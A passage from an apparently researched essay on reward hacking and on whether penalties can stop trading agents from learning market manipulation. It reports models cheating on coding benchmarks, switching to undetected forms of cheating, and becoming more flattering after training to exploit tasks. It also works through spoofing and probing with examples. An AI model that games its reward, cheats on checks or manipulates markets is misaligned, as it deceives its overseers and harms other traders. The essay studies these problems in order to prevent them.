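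They then tested one of the models on two other coding benchmarks, where cheating took a different form. As they increased the penalty in training, the share of apparently successful solutions that involved cheating fell from 38 to 15 per cent on one benchmark and from 14 to 3 per cent on the other, so the penalty reduced a kind of cheating that it didn't cover. But the rate on the first benchmark was only 3 per cent before any of this training. The penalty limited the increase, but the model still cheated five times as often as it had at the start.

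A narrower penalty did worse in a version of the same environment. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) penalized only one form of cheating. That form disappeared, but the model cheated in another way in about 26 per cent of its attempts. The researchers deliberately chose settings in which penalties fail, so the result doesn't show how often penalizing one form of cheating leads to another in practice.

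Ward and colleagues had more success when they used the detector without a penalty. They added two sets of parameters to the model, allowed only one set to learn from attempts the detector flagged, and deleted that set after training. Cheating of every form almost vanished, partly because the model had hardly tried any form but the detectable one during training. In six smaller environments, where they combined the method with some use of a penalty, it also reduced forms of cheating that the detector couldn't recognize. They note that the method can fail when what the deleted parameters learned doesn't extend to the undetected forms.

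In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) report that a detector trained on cheating in one domain helped suppress it in others. Cheating also spread between domains. A model trained to exploit coding tasks became more inclined to flatter users. Their detector reads the internal state of the learned model that assigns the reward. A trading agent's reward is mainly the change in its wealth, which has no internal state to read, so the method wouldn't apply directly.

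*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a paper on a language model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, reports that training the model on examples based on earlier cases of cheating improved its conduct. But a separate AI agent, set to look for weaknesses in the training tasks, found many that the developers hadn't seen before. The developers repaired the tasks rather than rely on the training alone, though the agent's findings don't show that the trained model would have used those weaknesses.

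*Countdown-Code* could use a broad penalty because every form of cheating there left a changed file. The different forms of market manipulation leave no common trace, so a penalty built from examples of spoofing is closer to the narrow penalty that Ward and colleagues tested.

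## Under what conditions would a list of prohibitions be complete?

A detector trained on known cases may miss a new form of manipulation, so a developer who relies on a list of prohibitions needs it to be complete. A list is complete if no manipulative strategy outside it earns a higher reward than the best honest one. This could be true if the agent has so few strategies that the developer can check them all, if the reward already counts everything the developer cares about, or if the market doesn't reward manipulation. Researchers have studied a formal version of each condition.

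### Few enough strategies to check

The developer would ideally train the agent on a reward that penalizes every form of manipulation. Since nobody can calculate that reward, the developer substitutes profit minus the penalties on the list. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when such a substitution is safe. They call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies, π and π′, in opposite order:

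J₁(π) > J₁(π′) but J₂(π) < J₂(π′).

J₁ is a policy's average total reward under the substitute, and J₂ is its average under the reward the developer really wants.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the owner values each clean room at one point but rewards the robot only for the attic and the bedroom. The robot can clean any combination of rooms, which gives it eight policies, and the owner's values and the robot's rewards never rank two of these in opposite order. If the owner rewards only the attic, the robot scores higher by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner would prefer the two rooms.

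Leaving even one room out of the substitute reward becomes unsafe if the robot can act at random. Suppose the reward leaves out the kitchen. A robot that cleans only the attic scores 1 and is worth 1 point to the owner. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten scores only 0.9, but is worth 1.9 points to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the agent may use any policy, including random ones, two reward functions can avoid such reversals only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same score. The same is true among policies that score close to the maximum.

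For a finite set of policies, by contrast, there is always a nontrivial substitute that ranks the policies differently but never reverses the order of any two. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the original proof uses without stating it. The vectors recording how often each policy takes each action in each state must not all lie on a single line.

A penalty list can be closed despite the result for random policies. In the earlier worked example, with penalties on both patterns, one large false order scores −320, layering scores −430 and honest trading scores 0. If the developer thinks the large order does more harm than layering, the penalized reward ranks these two in the wrong order and is therefore hackable. The list is still closed, because it only has to score honest trading above every manipulative option. An unhackable reward would have to get every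 comparison right. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict, and that a hackable reward doesn't always lead to hacking.

The result for finite sets shows only that a safe substitute exists, which doesn't guarantee that the developer's list provides one. A finite set can also be far too large to check. Byrd's learning agent had six actions and at most 128 situations, which allows up to 6^128 policies, or about 4 × 10^99, even if each policy always takes the same action in a given situation.

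If the developer has an accurate model of the market and the 128 situations capture everything that affects the outcome, standard methods can calculate the best policy from a table of 768 entries, one for each action in each situation. The developer could then examine that policy instead of checking them all one by one. This works however many policies there are, as long as the number of situations and actions is manageable. Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang did something similar when they calculated how large a fine makes an investor stop spoofing.

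A list of prohibitions that has no gaps in a simulator may still have one on a real exchange, because the simulator's model of the market can be wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that a wrong model can reverse the ranking of two policies even if the reward is right, and that the guarantee for finite sets doesn't extend to this kind of error. However, the paper derives a planning horizon within which a looser guarantee holds, so an agent that plans only a short way ahead is less exposed to the model's errors.

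Checking the finished agent is easier than checking every agent that training could produce. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition of Skalse and colleagues to just two policies, a reference policy and the policy that is best under a repaired reward. It proves that, in its setting, the repaired reward and the true reward don't rank these two in opposite order. A trading developer could likewise compare the trained agent with a simple honest one, but someone would still have to judge whether the trained agent misleads other traders.

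### What an agent loses when it can't cancel

A developer can also remove actions from those available to the algorithm. Cancelling orders is an obvious candidate, since spoofing, quote stuffing and order fading all use it, and Byrd's agent without that ability never triggered the detector. However, honest traders also need to cancel orders.

Suppose an agent wants to buy 300 shares in the invented book, where the best bid is 10.00 dollars and the best ask is 10.01. It bids 10.00 and waits. There is a 60 per cent chance that someone sells to it at that price, and a 40 per cent chance that the market first rises by one tick, in which case it cancels the bid and pays 10.02. Its average price is

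0.6 × 10.00 + 0.4 × 10.02 = 10.008 dollars,

which saves 60 cents on 300 shares compared with buying immediately at 10.01. If the agent can't cancel, buying at 10.02 leaves the old bid in the book, and it may end up with 600 shares. It would probably do better to buy immediately and give up the 60 cents. A market maker would lose much more, because it could no longer withdraw outdated quotes.

Even this restriction wouldn't make the list complete. Momentum ignition and successful probes need only orders that execute, and García Arenas's market maker may not need to cancel at all. The developer would also have to remove automatic expiry, which can replace a cancellation.

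Charging for cancellations would be a milder restriction. Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman (2018), in *A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation*, note that some researchers recommend such fees. Others argue that fees would discourage traders who supply liquidity and might slow a market's recovery from a crash.

### Nothing of value missing from the reward

Instead of listing forbidden patterns, a developer could try to account for every consequence that matters in the reward. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens if the reward leaves one out. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world, such as the quality and diversity of the videos on a website, but the agent's reward includes only some of them. Because resources are limited, the agent eventually can't raise one attribute without lowering another.

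Let x be a trading agent's profit and y the accuracy of the picture that other traders get from the order book, both in arbitrary units. The developer values the two equally, so utility is x + y. Suppose the market allows only combinations where x² + y² is at most 100. The agent starts at x = 6 and y = 8, and it is rewarded only for profit.

| Profit (x) | Accuracy (y) | Developer's utility (x + y) |
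|---|---|---|
| 6.00 | 8.00 | 14.00 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 8.00 | 6.00 | 14.00 |
| 9.00 | 4.36 | 13.36 |
| 10.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |

Training helps the developer at first. After profit reaches 7.07, the loss of accuracy outweighs each further gain in profit, and the last unit of profit reduces accuracy by 4.36 units.

The loss in this example is limited because accuracy can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can exceed any given amount if the missing attribute can fall far enough. Their proof relies on several assumptions:

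- Utility and the use of resources both change smoothly, without jumps, and both rise with every attribute.
- The agent keeps optimizing until its reward is as high as it can get.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.

Diminishing returns can satisfy the last assumption, because each extra unit of an attribute then adds less utility than the last for the resources it uses. In the paper's main example, a content recommendation system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The designers can include only two of these in the reward, and whichever two they choose, optimization eventually reduces total utility below its starting level.

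A penalty for spoofing adds one consideration to a trading agent's reward but leaves out others, such as how quickly market data reaches other traders. An agent can use quote stuffing to delay that data and profit from the delay. An omission is dangerous only if the agent can exploit it, which the model assumes is always possible. If the agent is too slow for quote stuffing, its developer can safely leave data speed out of the reward.

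In a simulator, the developer could try to cover every form of manipulation by subtracting all other traders' losses from the agent's reward. This would penalize manipulation that nobody has described, but it would also penalize ordinary competition, because a trader who buys at a good price often does so at the seller's expense. The book readers in Byrd's simulation lost money on average even when trading alongside the honest policy. The developer would have to subtract only the losses that an honest trader wouldn't have caused, which again requires a definition of honest trading.

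One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to make the agent leave the missing attributes as they are. A cap on how many shares the agent can display is a crude version of this, since it limits the agent's influence on what others see.

The other remedy is to revise the reward as the world changes. At each stage, the developer rewards the attributes that add the most utility for the resources they use. In the example, this ratio is 1/(2x) for profit and 1/(2y) for accuracy. At the start it is 1/12 for profit and 1/16 for accuracy, so the developer should reward profit. When both attributes reach 7.07, the ratios are equal and the developer should stop. The method works in the model if the developer checks often enough and the agent never wastes resources. An agent that may waste them could destroy much of the accuracy for a tiny gain in profit, and the only sure protection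 is to switch it off immediately.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among works on limiting how hard a system optimizes. For the trading agent, that would mean stopping training at the point shown in the second row of the table, but a developer who measures only profit can't tell when training has reached it.

### Prices that don't reward round trips

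If manipulation were unprofitable, the list could be very short or even empty. Economists have worked out when manipulation through trades is unprofitable. A round trip is a series of trades that leaves the trader with as many shares as at the start. *Cross-impact and no-dynamic-arbitrage* (2016) defines price manipulation as a round trip with a negative expected cost, so it earns money on average simply because the trades move the price.

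Suppose that every 100 shares bought permanently raise the price by one cent, every 100 sold lower it by one cent, and each trade executes halfway between the prices before and after it. Starting from a price of 10.00, a trader buys 300 shares in three equal trades, at 10.005, 10.015 and 10.025. The shares cost 3,004.50 dollars, and the price is now 10.03. The trader then sells all 300 in a single trade. The price falls back to 10.00, so the average sale price is 10.015 and the trader receives 3,004.50 dollars. After paying the spread and fees, the trader has lost money.

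Splitting the trades differently wouldn't help. If each share moves the price by k dollars from a starting price of P, buying q shares costs

Pq + kq²/2

however the trader divides the purchase, and selling them brings in the same amount.

This is no longer true if the effect grows with the square root of a trade's size. Three purchases of 100 shares still raise the price by three cents, but a single sale of 300 lowers it by only 1.73 cents. The trader again pays an average of 10.015 but now sells at an average of about 10.021, for a profit of 1.90 dollars before costs. The price also ends higher than it started, and the trader can repeat the same trades.

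Huberman and Stanzl (2004), in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, define quasi-arbitrage as a series of trades with unlimited expected profit, even relative to the risk. They prove that if trades have a permanent effect on price that doesn't vary over time, only a linear effect rules out quasi-arbitrage. If trades also have a temporary effect, only the permanent part has to be linear.

Later work refined this result. *No-dynamic-arbitrage and market impact* (Gatheral, 2010) shows that an effect that fades exponentially must also be linear to rule out profitable round trips. *Permanent market impact can be nonlinear* (2013) constructs a model in which the total effect of a large order is nonlinear and round trips are still unprofitable.

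Alfonsi and Schied (2010) studied the absence of price manipulation in models of the limit order book itself. The shape of the price effect may matter less in these models. For example, if nobody refills the book, taking 300 shares moves the price to the same level whether the trader takes them in one trade or in three. The square-root trick fails in this case because it depends on a difference between one trade and three.

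A linear effect on price doesn't rule out profitable manipulation if its size changes predictably. Suppose 100 shares move the price by one cent in the morning but only half a cent in the afternoon. A trader who buys 300 shares in the morning and sells them in the afternoon earns $2.25 before costs. *Optimal execution and price manipulations in time-varying limit order books* (2012) deals with markets whose liquidity changes in this way. In both of these examples, though, a one-cent spread would cost the trader $3 and turn the profit into a loss.

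A trader can also manipulate the price of one asset by trading a related one. Suppose that buying 100 shares of A raises the price of B by two cents, but trading B doesn't affect A. A trader buys 100 shares of B, then 100 of A, sells B at the higher price, and then sells A. If each share's effect on its own price is linear, the trades in A break even and the trader earns two dollars on B. This profit disappears if trading B moves A as much as trading A moves B. *Cross-impact and no-dynamic-arbitrage* examines which effects between assets rule out such profits.

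These theorems identify the models in which round trips can't be profitable, but don't show that any real market fits one. Gatheral and Schied found in *Dynamical models of market impact and algorithms for order execution* (2011) that a large class of models allows price manipulation. Momentum ignition depends on the kind of response that a linear model excludes. For example, where many stop-loss orders are waiting at one level, the price may barely react to selling until it reaches that level and then drop sharply.

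A developer could easily misread a simulation for this reason. *Option market making with hedging-induced market impact* (2025) proves that its model allows no profitable round trips, including those that begin with trades meant to influence the price. This is a sensible consistency check, but an agent trained in such a market would never learn momentum ignition, and the developer might credit the penalty for a result that follows from the simulator's design.

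### Profit without a round trip

The theorems cover how trades move prices, but a spoofer profits from orders that don't trade. Tao, Day and colleagues (2020), in *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading*, give an example in which a trader wants to buy two shares. One share is for sale at 10 and another at 11, so buying both immediately costs 21. If the trader waits, both prices rise by one with probability p and otherwise fall by one. The average cost of waiting is

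19(1 − p) + 23p = 19 + 4p,

which is also 21 if p is one half.

The trader can make a price fall more likely by displaying a false offer to sell one share while waiting. But someone accepts the offer with probability q, and the trader must then buy back the extra share at a price higher by one. The average cost becomes 19 + 4p + q, where p is lower than before. If the false offer reduces p from 0.5 to 0.4 and q is 0.2, the cost is 20.80, which is 0.20 less than without spoofing. If q is 0.5, the cost is 21.10, which is 0.10 more than without spoofing.

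The trader in this example does not need a round trip in which their own purchases raise the price, so a perfectly linear response to trades would not prevent the spoofing. The theorems also do not cover quote stuffing and order fading, because they depend on delays, or probing, because it depends on information. To make these strategies unprofitable, an exchange would have to change what traders can see or when they can act.

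### Hiding part of the book

Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman proposed hiding the best few price levels on each side of the book. If the exchange hides one level of the invented book, traders see only bids at 9.99 or lower and offers at 10.02 or higher. The spoofer in their model must then place its false bid one tick behind the first visible bid, at 9.98 instead of 9.99, where it has less influence.

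They tested this in a simulated market with 64 ordinary traders, who could choose between strategies that use the book and strategies that don't, and one trader who could spoof. Hiding levels of the book greatly reduced both the price rise that spoofing caused and the spoofer's profit. In some markets, the trader gave up spoofing. There, honest trading was at least as profitable as the simulated form of spoofing, even with no penalty for spoofing.

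Hiding levels of the order book gave honest traders less information. With one or two levels hidden, strategies that use the book generally remained competitive. With four hidden, far fewer traders could use them profitably in some markets. On balance, hiding one or two levels benefited ordinary traders in markets where the security's value changed slowly or moderately. Where its value changed quickly, even one hidden level did more harm than good, because the information was out of date by the time it became visible.

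In a further experiment, the spoofer tried to find the hidden prices by placing a bid for one unit slightly above the best visible bid. If this revealed a hidden bid, the spoofer cancelled the small bid and placed its large false order just behind the hidden one. Otherwise it tried again at another price.

Probing could increase the spoofer's profit in these tests, but only with enough attempts. With the smallest price step, the spoofer had to be allowed between 5 and 19 attempts at a time before it earned significantly more than it had without probing. Larger steps required fewer attempts, but more of the probes executed by accident, and in some markets the largest steps never earned more than spoofing without probing. Trying to expose several hidden levels at once failed completely. Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman conclude that the effort and risk outweigh the gains. Part of that risk is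 that so many cancellations would make the spoofer easier to identify, which the simulated profits don't take into account. Probing might therefore be worthwhile for an agent that isn't monitored.

A partly hidden book may make probing more attractive to other traders, since there are more hidden orders to discover. Hiding part of the book does little against momentum ignition, which works through trades. Quote stuffing could still slow the exchange's own computers, even if the exchange published fewer of the resulting changes. The experiment didn't include these strategies, so these points are inferences from how the strategies work.

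Tao and colleagues report that the Korea Exchange tried something similar in 2002, when it stopped publishing the total quantity on each side of the book to prevent spoofing. At the same time, it began to show quantities at ten price levels instead of five. Spoofers could no longer influence a published total, but they could display false orders at more prices, so simply comparing spoofing before and after 2002 can't separate the effects of the two changes.

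### Trading in batches

In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, say a tenth of a second, and then executes compatible orders at a single price. This mainly weakens strategies that depend on speed. In the earlier example of quote stuffing, a fast trader bought shares worth 10.03 at a market maker's outdated offer of 10.01. In a batch auction, several traders could notice the offer before the interval ended. They would have to outbid each other, which would push the price toward 10.03 and leave the market maker with little or no loss. A ten-millisecond delay would matter only if it overlapped with the end of the interval. That would happen about one time in ten if the delay came at random, and more often if a trader could time it.

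Order fading also becomes harder if all exchanges hold their auctions at the same moment, because a market maker can no longer learn about a sale on one exchange in time to cancel its offers on another. Fading remains possible if each exchange keeps its own schedule.

Batch auctions do much less against spoofing if the exchange displays the waiting orders between auctions. A trader can show a large false bid, let others react to it, and cancel it just before the next auction. Keeping all orders secret until the auction ends would prevent this, but honest traders would lose the information too. Momentum ignition can continue from one auction to the next, and a trader can still use a small order to detect a hidden one.

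Honest traders would wait an average of half an interval, or 50 milliseconds in this example. The delay hardly matters to a pension fund, but it matters to a trader who needs to buy in one market and sell in another at the same time. Market makers might also display less, because they could no longer withdraw duplicate offers after a sale elsewhere. These effects follow from the auction rules, and their size would depend on the market.

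### More liquid markets

Making a market more liquid could weaken spoofing without hiding any information from traders. In *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, Gu, Wang and colleagues simulated a market with 12 traders who read the order book, 12 who ignored it, a market maker and a spoofer. They created nine levels of liquidity by changing how close the market maker's orders were to the security's estimated value and to each other. The spoofer displayed a false bid for 200 units one tick below the best bid and offered one unit for sale.

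One version of the spoofer always offered its unit just above the estimated value. A second used the most profitable offer price found by a search in each market, and a third used reinforcement learning to choose the price. All three were much less profitable when liquidity was high, but they made money at every liquidity level tested.

The spoofer's best offer price also changed with liquidity, from 10 ticks above the estimated value in the most liquid market to 140 ticks above it in the least liquid one. In a liquid market, it therefore sold more often for a smaller profit each time. Speed also mattered more in the most liquid market, where a spoofer that could act about every 50 steps, instead of about every 167, earned 34.5 per cent more, compared with only 12.6 per cent more in the least liquid one.

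Gu and colleagues give two reasons why liquidity helps. The market maker's low offers give traders who read the book evidence that they can buy cheaply, which counteracts the false bid. These offers also compete with the spoofer's offer, so the spoofer has to accept a lower price. The two more profitable spoofers still harmed traders who read the book, especially in less liquid markets. Traders who ignored the book gained because they could sell to the misled buyers at higher prices.

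Martínez-Miranda and colleagues had thought liquidity helps spoofing because it lets the manipulator trade faster. Tao and colleagues' model does not settle whether it helps, since liquidity may affect both how strongly the price responds to a false order and how likely someone is to fill that order.

Someone also has to provide the liquidity. The simulated market maker could observe the security's current value exactly, so it could place many orders close to that value with little risk of trading at a bad price. A real market maker knows less and would lose money to better-informed traders if it did the same. An exchange might have to pay it to quote so generously, and would probably recover the cost from its other customers. More liquidity should make momentum ignition more expensive, since the trader has to buy more shares to move the price. But it wouldn't prevent the delays that quote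 stuffing exploits, and the extra orders may disappear when someone tries to trade with them.

Gu and colleagues didn't include a trader who made the same offers as the spoofer but without the false bid. Such a trader might also earn money by selling above the estimated value, so the spoofer's profit doesn't show how much the deception added. A list that omitted spoofing would be complete in these markets only if the honest seller earned at least as much as the spoofer. Adding that seller to all nine markets would show whether it does at some level of liquidity.
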